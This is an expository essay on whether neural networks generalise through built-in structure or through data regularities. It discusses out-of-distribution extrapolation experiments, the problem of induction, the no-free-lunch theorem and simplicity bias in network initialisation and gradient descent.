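# Whether neural networks generalise through built-in structure or through regularities in their data

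## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training data, and what could explain it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the words of a sentence. A series of layers multiplies, adds and otherwise transforms these numbers to produce an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights are set by training on examples, yet a trained network often gives sensible answers on inputs quite unlike those examples. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to what engineers built into the network before training, above all its architecture, which is how its parts are connected. Others attribute it to data regularities, which are statistical patterns in the examples, such as the tendency of neighbouring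 pixels to have similar colours.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired answer. It then applies gradient descent, working out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moving the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, outputs w times its input, and should output 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. More steps bring w towards 3. A real network adjusts all its weights at once in the same way, over many examples.

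Those examples come from a training distribution, the source from which they are drawn, described by how often each kind of example occurs. The test distribution is the source of the examples on which the network is later tested. Even when the two are the same, fitting the training data does not guarantee doing well on new examples. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, imagines a filing cabinet that stores every training example together with its answer. Its training error is zero, but it is useless for anything new. Many functions fit the same examples, and which one the learner arrives at depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything other than the training data that makes it prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well. Isola also gives an example of the opposite failure, a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on pictures of cats.

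### Four ways for an input to be new

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The term covers at least four situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

The input may come in a new style or from a new domain. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) describes a standard exercise in which a network must recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, after training that left out one of these styles. Subtler changes of style can also reduce performance. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to spot tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. It ranked a tumour image above a normal one about 99.8 percent of the time on images from those hospitals, but only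 75.4 percent of the time on images from a hospital with a different staining procedure. Guessing would give 50 percent.

An input may also combine familiar parts in a new way. Rohlfs gives the example of a picture of a lion on a city block, which some popular image classifiers get wrong although lions and streets are both common in photographs. Language is full of such cases, since a speaker can put known words into sentences nobody has said before.

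An input may also be longer than any in training, as when a network that trained on sums of ten-digit numbers gets twenty digits. And a value may lie outside the trained range. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbital periods of planets that circle close to their stars, within half the Earth's distance from the Sun. Its error was 6.9 percent on such planets and 79.0 percent on planets further out. (The kinds overlap a little. Position 600 in a text is a number outside the range for a network that never trained past position 500.)

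### What could be responsible

Five main factors could explain generalisation beyond the training data: the architecture, the input format, the initial weights, the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent, with its step sizes and stopping point) and the data. For example, when Aguilar and colleagues changed the input format by re-rendering every tissue image in one common set of stain colours, the figure for the unfamiliar hospital rose from 75.4 to 98.4 percent.

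A network's built-in structure consists of its architecture, input format and initial weights, which are all set before training begins. The optimiser is part of the inductive bias but acts during training. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) adds several smaller items to the inductive bias, including penalties on large weights and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of examples, such as mirrored photographs. Augmentation reflects an engineer's assumptions, but it works by changing which examples the network trains on, so it belongs more naturally with the data.

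Five architectures come up again and again in the experiments.

In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight and adds up the results. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, most often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This design builds in very little structure. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of computing the centre of mass of a set of planets. Listing the planets in a different order doesn't change the answer, but a fully connected network has no such assumption built in. In the worst case, it must learn each ordering separately, and eight planets can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

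A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across an image and applies it at every position. This builds in two assumptions. Locality means that each part of the output depends only on a nearby part of the input. Equivariance to shifts means that moving the input moves the output to match, because pairs of points with the same relative position are treated the same way (*Grid-to-Graph*, 2021). With these assumptions, a three-by-three convolution needs only nine weights to turn a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels into another of the same size, whereas a fully connected layer needs about a million. Battaglia and colleagues attribute the success of these assumptions to the images themselves, in which nearby pixels vary together and the statistics are much the same everywhere. A fully connected network could in principle compute whatever a convolutional one does, but according to *The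 Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), training is very unlikely to find such a solution unless the engineer imposes the constraint.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it uses the same rule to combine the new item with its hidden state, a running summary of the earlier items. This structure builds in order, along with the assumption that what holds at one point in the sequence holds at another. Recent items also have a shorter path to the output than distant ones.

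The transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. Each layer computes a relevance score for every pair of positions in the input, then sets each position's new content to an average over the other positions, weighted by those scores. Any position can therefore draw directly on any other, however distant, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length. The scoring rule is learned and is the same at every position. It does not depend on order, so the engineer has to supply positional information, which is anything that tells a sequence model the order of its inputs. This may be a code attached to each position, or a restriction that lets each position draw only on earlier ones.

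State-space models, such as S4D and Mamba, return to the running summary used by recurrent networks. In the simplest form, the new state is a fixed matrix times the old state plus another matrix times the new input. In Mamba, the update also varies with the input. Because each state depends on the one before it, these models, like recurrent networks, track the order of inputs without a separate positional code.

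### A sine wave inside and outside the window

Suppose a network is trained on points from the curve y = sin x for x between −π and π, one full wave, and then tested on the next wave, from π to 3π.

In a small ReLU network that takes x as input, each unit contributes a flat line joined to a sloping one, so the network's output is a chain of straight segments. With enough segments, the output follows the sine wave closely inside the window. Past the last joint, it continues in a straight line. The sine crosses zero at π with a slope of −1, so an idealised network that has fitted it well leaves the window at that slope.

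A second model takes two inputs, sin x and cos x, and outputs a·sin x + b·cos x. Two training points are enough to determine a and b. At x = 0 the answer is 0, so b = 0, and at x = π/2 the answer is 1, so a = 1.

| x | True value | Straight-line continuation | Model with periodic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −1.57 | −1 |
| 2π | 0 | −3.14 | 0 |
| 5π/2 | 1 | −4.71 | 1 |
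| 3π | 0 | −6.28 | 0 |

Real networks behave this way. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on a sine wave, and outside the training range the ReLU version continued in a straight line. They also proved that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width eventually becomes linear in every direction, and that networks with tanh units, whose output flattens at both ends, eventually level off to a constant. Aguilar and colleagues compared the error inside and outside the training window for a deeper tanh network. Inside the window, the error was 0.3 percent whether the network received x or the pair sin x and cos x. Outside, it was 155.9 percent with x and 0.3 percent with the pair.

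Supplying sin x as an input arguably gives the network the answer. Ziyin and colleagues gave a weaker hint by replacing the ReLU with an activation function that combines a linear term and a periodic one, without specifying the wave's frequency. The network found the frequency but got the amplitude slightly wrong. Recurrent networks offer another route. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, when fed their own predictions, they continue a signal reasonably well, provided the immediate past reliably indicates what comes next.

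A model's ability to extrapolate can also come from data it was trained on earlier. TimesFM, a forecasting model previously trained on a large collection of time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9 percent and no periodic input. Aguilar and colleagues then gave it points from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine inside the window but diverges sharply outside it. The points inside the window could hardly have shown which curve was right, and TimesFM forecast a wave again, missing the polynomial by 99.8 percent. Its tendency to forecast waves probably comes from the earlier data, though this experiment does not separate the effect of that data from that of the model's architecture.

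### What "explained by" can mean

The second model in the table needed both its periodic inputs and its two data points. Asking which did more is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area more to its length or to its width. CfEY's *Genetic Nurture* (2021) traces this comparison, the standard reply to the same question in psychology about genes and upbringing, to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb. The geneticist Richard Lewontin makes the same point with the example of two men building a wall, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first printed in 1974). If both men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, one can't meaningfully separate their shares of the work.

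The question of why a group of rectangles differ in area does have an answer. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability* points out that these differences can be due entirely to length. Rectangles of 2 by 5, 4 by 5 and 6 by 5 have areas of 10, 20 and 30, and since they all have the same width, length accounts for the whole spread. Each rectangle still needs width to have any area. If the lengths were equal and the widths unequal, width would account for all the differences.

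In *Expanding the causal menu*, Planer and Pain (2024) use a fire to distinguish causes that change from causes that are present throughout. Striking a match and the presence of oxygen both cause the fire, but the oxygen was already there, and only the striking was new. Similarly, in a survey of a hundred transformers, architecture will account for none of the differences among them because they all share it, but a fully connected network might still have done worse.

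To find out what explains a network's generalisation, one has to retrain it with one factor changed and the others held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equivalent thought experiment for human height, in which a tall student and a short one are cloned and each clone grows up in the other's surroundings. Researchers can't do this with people, but they routinely do the equivalent with networks, even keeping the initial weights and the order of examples the same.

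Isola reproduces results from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that varied first the labels and then the architecture. A convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes classified 85.75 percent of new photographs correctly. When the training labels were randomly shuffled, the same network still fitted its training set perfectly but scored 9.78 percent on new photographs, which is chance level. A fully connected network of similar size, trained on the true labels, also fitted its training set perfectly and scored 52.39 percent. Both changes made a large difference, so neither built-in structure nor regularities in the data can explain the whole result alone. However, the test photographs were of the same kind as the training photographs, and the two networks differ in more than convolution.

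Aguilar and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on longer inputs, in which models labelled each position in a sequence by its place in a repeating cycle. A transformer, Mamba and S4D all continued the cycle past the trained length with at most 0.2 percent error when their positional code matched the cycle, but mislabelled about 98 or 99 percent of positions with the standard code. Almost all of the difference therefore came from the positional code rather than the architecture. Position was by design the only useful clue, so the result may not carry over to tasks in which content matters.

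Lewontin warns that the effect of one factor can depend on the values of the others, which applies to every such experiment. For example, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on y = x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them up to x = 10. Replacing the numbers with their logarithms turns this curve into a straight line. This cut the error of SINDy, a method that here fits straight lines, from 61.8 to 3.8 percent, but cut a neural network's error only from 85.1 to 83.3 percent. Someone who tested only the network would have concluded that the input format hardly matters.

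## Can data alone tell a learner how to go on?

A learner that has only the points inside a training window needs some further reason to continue them as a sine wave rather than as the polynomial that nearly matches it there. This is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

### Hume and Goodman

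David Hume posed the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that even after we have seen two kinds of thing occur together often or always, we have "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond those" we have experienced (quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*).

Take the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. According to Hume, it rests on the principle that nature is uniform, so that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this principle, because there is no contradiction in a world where the sun stops rising. Experience can't prove it either. Nature has been uniform so far, but to infer that it will stay uniform, one has to assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is the very point at issue. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out, the sceptical conclusion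 needs both halves of the argument. If only logic failed, experience might still give us good grounds. Hume's own view was that habit, not reason, carries us from past to future. (Kant's reply was that the mind itself supplies the concept of cause.)

In 1946, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle that remains even if we grant that nature is uniform, which he called the new riddle of induction. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" means blue until that date and green from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The advice to "just continue the pattern" thus leads to two predictions for 2030, green emeralds and blue ones. Another thousand green emeralds observed before 2030 would fit both patterns equally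 well.

Goodman argued that whether green is a simpler hypothesis than grue depends on which words one starts with. Green seems simpler to people who start with "green" and "blue", because they have to define grue using an arbitrary date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen from then on", so to them green would be the hypothesis with the arbitrary date.

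Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description in some general-purpose language, much like a programming language. He proves that, given any finite set of observations and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, each hypothesis has the shortest description in some language. This effect is limited because switching between two given languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount. For any one language, enough data will eventually outweigh a bad starting preference, but no finite amount is enough for every language.

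Aaronson and colleagues also give a version for neural networks. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the photographs is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another rule does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the answers when it is yellow. A network can represent both rules about equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the training photographs alone can't explain why, because both rules fit all of them.

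### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, expressed this kind of worry mathematically. Suppose there is a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a learner is tested only on inputs that were absent from its training set. Every learning algorithm gets exactly half of these unseen inputs wrong on average, when all possible labellings of the inputs are given equal weight.

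A small example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows why. A bowl of porridge is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. The learner tries six of the eight kinds and finds none of them tasty. Two kinds remain untried, so only 2 × 2 = 4 of the 256 labellings fit what the learner has seen. The table shows how many mistakes three different learners would make on the two untried kinds.

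| True labels of the two untried kinds | Learner predicts "not, not" | Learner predicts "tasty, tasty" | Learner predicts "not, tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, not | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| not, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, not | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each learner averages one mistake on the two unseen bowls, and so does a learner that makes the remaining prediction, "tasty, not". The six seen bowls could have been labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each way fits a different four of the 256 labellings. The average error rate is one half in each group of four, so it is one half overall. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs, because exactly half of the labellings that fit the data call any given unseen input tasty. With seven binary features instead of three, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ labellings, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*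 (2023) notes, and the average is still one half.

Cross-validation is the standard practice of setting aside part of the training data, training several algorithms on the rest, and keeping the one that does best on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem covers both, since each is a rule for turning training data into predictions. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that each beats the other equally often, if one weights every win by its size. He grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation.

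### What the theorem does not show

As Wolpert has always said, the theorem doesn't imply that all algorithms do equally well in practice. In 2020 he described the equal weighting of labellings as a tool for proving other results, and he does not advocate it as a description of the world.

The result also depends on how one scores mistakes. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the score is the squared error. A learner that always answers 0 or 1 then averages 0.5 on unseen inputs, while a learner that always answers 0.5 gets a better average, 0.25, without having learned anything. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), deals with comparisons in which some algorithms do perform better than others.

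The no free lunch theorem is also not specifically about out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, since an input the learner has not seen may still be typical of its training data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) stresses the difference between a problem on which a learner does badly and a change in the inputs that makes a previously successful learner fail.

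The main objection to the average is that giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that observed cases carry no information about unobserved ones. After six tasteless bowls, the chance that the seventh is tasty is still one half, as it would be after six million. On the same assumption, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) puts it, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. All learners perform equally well on average under this assumption because it describes what Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

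Goldblum and colleagues quantify the objection. Almost all of the labellings in the average have no pattern. At most about one in 500,000 strings of zeros and ones of a given length has a description at least 20 digits shorter than the string, whereas real data sets can be compressed a great deal.

Wolpert replies that even if the world doesn't weight all labellings equally, someone who recommends an algorithm still has to show that the actual weighting favours it. If one averages over all possible weightings, all algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings has the same fault as averaging over labellings, since it also treats every possibility alike without justification. They are right, but Wolpert's demand still has some force, because knowing that the world is regular doesn't tell anyone which regularities to expect.

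A weaker claim holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some labelling on which it fails and another learner succeeds. One such labelling gives each unseen input the opposite of the label the learner predicts. A second learner that always outputs this labelling, whatever the data, makes no mistakes. So no learner is best in every situation, and each must have an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

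### Guarantees that are relative to a model

Learning theory nonetheless contains many proofs that particular methods work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile them with the no-free-lunch theorem by pointing out that many algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. A model here is a set of candidate functions, such as everything that a network of a certain design can compute. The simplest method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If there are |F| candidates and n examples, the expected error rate of this choice exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

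√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this comes to 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the true labelling is. A method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes is likewise guaranteed to end up close to the worst candidate, so the usual method is better in a clear sense.

The bound is useful only because the set of candidates is limited. Twenty binary features allow about a million different inputs. If the candidates include every possible labelling of those inputs, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 36 million examples. That is about 35 for each possible input, so the learner could simply look up the answers.

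Wolpert disputes how much these guarantees establish. They count mistakes on all inputs, including those in the training set, and he argues that applying them to unseen inputs alone always requires an assumption about which labellings are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, in practice, counting mistakes on all inputs usually gives nearly the same figure as counting them only on unseen inputs. But they concede that the guarantees have a more basic limit. A guarantee compares the chosen function with the best candidate in the model but gives no reason to think that any candidate is good, even if the model was chosen for its simplicity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no model, simple or otherwise, has an absolute justification.

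This reply means that a defender of induction has to justify particular assumptions rather than one principle behind all inductive inference. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, accused Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother. A doctor and an astronomer can each rely on assumptions about their own subject without a general principle that nature is uniform. Their assumptions still need support, presumably from earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so Hume's problem arises again for those inferences.

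The guarantee is of limited use for neural networks for two reasons. First, it requires the training and test examples to come independently from the same source, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs. Second, Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning. A network's architecture allows an enormous range of functions, and gradient descent reaches only some of them.

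### Two results for inputs outside the training distribution

Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They assume that each input consists of n features, such as the columns of a spreadsheet, and that the true answer depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only "sparse" rules, meaning rules that use at most k features. The features used by the true rule or the learned rule must have the same joint distribution in training and testing, but all other features may change in any way.

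Under these assumptions, a learned rule that fits every training example will, with high probability, have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training examples this takes is proportional to

(d + k log n) / ε,

where d measures how flexible the rules are once one has fixed which features they use. The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is low: going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

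The proof compares how often the learned rule and the true rule disagree in training and in testing. Whether they disagree about an input depends only on the features they use, and those features have the same distribution in both settings. Disagreements are therefore equally common in both, so the limit that ordinary learning theory places on them in training also holds in testing.

The theorem gives no guarantee for the rule that swaps cats and dogs, because that rule uses a pixel that is always red in training and yellow in testing. In the grue case, which is slightly different, suppose the stones are emeralds and sapphires, and the learner has two features, the kind of stone and the date. The rule that emeralds are green and sapphires blue needs only the kind of stone, while the grue rule also needs the date, so a learner that can use only one feature can't learn the grue rule.

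Goodman's reply applies here too. If we replace the kind of stone with a feature that equals 1 for emeralds before 2030 and for sapphires afterwards, the grue rule needs only this feature, while the ordinary rule also needs the date. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their explanation depends on the learner receiving the world through a privileged set of features, as when sight and hearing provide separate channels. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. But Goodman's change of features isn't a rotation, so the extension doesn't answer his objection.

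One illustration of the idea uses census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The model was trained on Californians, then tested on new Californians and on Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 available columns the model used. With about 100 columns, its accuracy (averaged over the two income groups) was 87.5 percent on Californians and 86.8 percent on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6 percent on Californians but only 77.3 percent on Texans. The California data alone would barely have revealed this difference. The result shows an association between using more columns and doing worse on Texans, but it does not test the theorem, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

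Aguilar and colleagues prove a negative result, which limits what anyone can learn from data in a single training window. Suppose that one of two known curves produced the data, and that the typical gap between them inside the window (the root mean square) is at most ε. The learner sees n points with random noise of standard deviation σ. Then no method of choosing between the curves, cross-validation included, can guarantee a probability of being right above

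Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

whichever curve is the true one. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, so Φ(0) is one half.

Their example is again the sine and its near match, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π, the two typically differ by about 0.0016. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the noise is 0.1, a learner with 100 points has at most a 53 percent chance of choosing the correct curve. With 10,000 points the limit rises to 79 percent, and with a million there is effectively no limit. The theorem therefore concerns limited, noisy data and doesn't show that the two curves are indistinguishable in principle.

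Aguilar and colleagues contrast this with the no-free-lunch theorem. Assuming a smooth world rules out most of Wolpert's labellings, but it doesn't help choose between these two curves, since both are smooth. Simplicity doesn't clearly help either, because, as in Goodman's argument, it depends on the terms one starts with. The sine is shorter to write for someone who already has a sine function, and the polynomial is shorter for someone who has only addition and multiplication.

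A little data from just outside the window helps. In 300 trials with data from a sine, cross-validation inside the window chose the periodic inputs 244 times and wrongly chose one of two polynomials 56 times. Scoring the same options on a thin strip just beyond the window gave the right choice every time. The noise was too low for the theorem to rule out a correct choice, so the 56 errors show a weakness of cross-validation rather than the limit set by the theorem.

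The two results are compatible. If the only feature is x, and the test values of x lie outside the training window, then the condition in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee. But if the features are sin x and cos x, and x is spread evenly over one full wave in training and the next in testing, then the features have the same distribution in both. The theorem then applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the wave is above zero. It applies because of the choice of features, and nothing in the training window forced that choice.

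### Where the bias may come from

A learner therefore needs some inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, quoted in *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020), that without any bias a learner classifies new cases no better than a lookup table does. But a bias can also make generalisation worse. In one experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, the target was periodic in four interacting coordinates. A network given the correct periodic inputs for only some of the coordinates had an out-of-distribution error of 0.50 to 0.60, while a network without any periodic inputs had an error of 0.35.

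The bias need not lie in the architecture. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any rule that turns training sets into predictions, whichever part of the system produces the rule. In the census experiment, the bias came from a penalty on the weights. Aguilar and colleagues list architecture, earlier training, data augmentation, input format and knowledge of the subject as possible sources. Earlier training can't be the original source, though, because the first round of learning also needed a bias.

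The bias does not have to be specific to one domain either. Goldblum and colleagues argue against designing a separate learner for each kind of problem, which engineers often justify with the no-free-lunch theorem. They argue that real data sets from very different fields share a good deal of structure. If so, a single general preference, such as a simplicity bias, could serve in all of them. Such a learner would do worse than others on some patternless labellings, but hardly anyone needs to solve those problems.

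## What does a network favour before training, and does the world favour the same?

A general preference for simple functions can explain generalisation only if networks have that preference and the problems people give them have simple answers. Research on whether networks have it grew out of a puzzle about random labels.

### The random-label puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the experiment that Isola reproduces, in which a network fits random labels perfectly. They got similar results with several architectures, and even when they replaced the photographs with noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network memorised 95.2 percent of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

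This was hard to reconcile with learning theory, whose guarantees are useful only when the set of candidate functions is limited. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that gradient descent can't be restricting networks to a small part of what their architecture can express, because they would then have failed to fit the random labels. The usual extra constraints didn't explain the success on real labels either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off data augmentation and the penalty on large weights, a convolutional network's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent.

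Ten years later, the experiment is history, and researchers no longer see a contradiction in it. A limited set of candidates is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a learner can do well on one particular source without such a guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues find a common idea in the newer explanations: a network can represent almost anything, but among the functions that fit its training data perfectly, it tends to settle on a simple one. When the labels are true, a simple function fits them. When they are random, only complicated functions do, so the network ends up with one of those and does no better than chance on new examples. (It still learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that earlier training on random labels can help or hurt a network on a later task.)

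### Random weights produce simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for this tendency in untrained networks. They used Boolean functions, which label each row of zeros and ones 0 or 1, as in the porridge example. With seven digits in a row, each function is a string of 128 outputs, and a small network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units can produce nearly all of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings.

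The researchers drew the network's weights at random, recorded the resulting function, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some functions kept recurring, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), or about 1 in 89 for the most common. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

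The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is again the length of the shortest description, known as Kolmogorov complexity, but no procedure can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a measure based on the Lempel–Ziv method of file compression, which gives repetitive strings a low score. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, while a record of 128 coin tosses usually scores high.

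They explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory. If K(f) is the measured complexity of a function f, the probability that random weights produce it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, a function whose description is 20 bits longer has a ceiling about a million times lower.

The bound holds because common functions can be given short codes. Anyone who knows the network's design could in principle work out how often each function arises and give the most common functions the shortest codes, as Morse code gives E a single dot. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would get a code of about 10 bits. If the design itself is simple to describe, every common function therefore has a short description, and a function with only long descriptions must be rare. The bound only limits how common complex functions can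 be. It allows some simple functions to be rare too, and it doesn't prove that a given network has any bias, so the experiment is needed to test for one.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the bias to how the weights enter the network's computation. Networks whose random weights happen to fit their training data also do well on new data, but not when a specially built "unbiased learner" replaces the usual architecture.

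### Weakening the bias

Even if networks lean towards simple functions, they might generalise for some other reason. Testing this means changing the bias while keeping everything else fixed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using the same Boolean functions and a network with tanh units. Drawing the initial weights from a wider normal distribution makes such a network behave more chaotically and weakens its bias towards simple functions.

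The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random gets half the test inputs wrong. Both networks did better than that on simple target functions, though the one with the weaker bias made many more mistakes than the other. Both did badly on very complex targets.

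The weaker bias was still strong by ordinary standards. With the widest weights, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This is not enough to make simple functions more likely overall, because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions 100 bits more complex are together about a million times as likely.

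In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Once the limit was high enough to include the target function, raising it further made the unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network. The ability to represent complicated functions therefore does little harm if a network rarely produces them, which resolves much of the random-label puzzle.

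Wider initial weights might also have made gradient descent work less well. But the researchers could predict the main pattern in the complexity of the trained functions without considering gradient descent, using only how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how many mistakes those functions make. They found a similar fall in accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those problems were too large for the same check.

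### What gradient descent adds

If random weights already favour simple functions, gradient descent may merely be a fast way to find a function that fits. One can test this by comparing stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time, with "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a network fits every training example. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often each method arrives at each function, and found that the frequencies agree to a first approximation. It concludes that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias.

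Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a larger role for SGD than an earlier study had. They trained networks on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. On new images, guess and check reached 82.8 percent accuracy and SGD reached 96.3 percent. The earlier study had found the two about equal, but it started SGD from oversized weights, which made training stall early. With those weights, SGD scored only 83.6 percent. Widening the network helped SGD and did little for guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers affected both methods alike, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

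Width and depth also have opposite effects in a simplified setting called matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check gets worse as the layers widen, until it does no better than ignoring the data. As the number of layers grows, it improves towards perfection. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

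The amount of data may explain why other experiments disagree. Guess and check is far too slow for more than a few dozen examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits its training set. The table compares this estimate with the test accuracy from gradient descent for the smallest of the paper's three networks, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

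| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Lead in points | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 42% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 50% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 54% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 40% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 38% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 28% |

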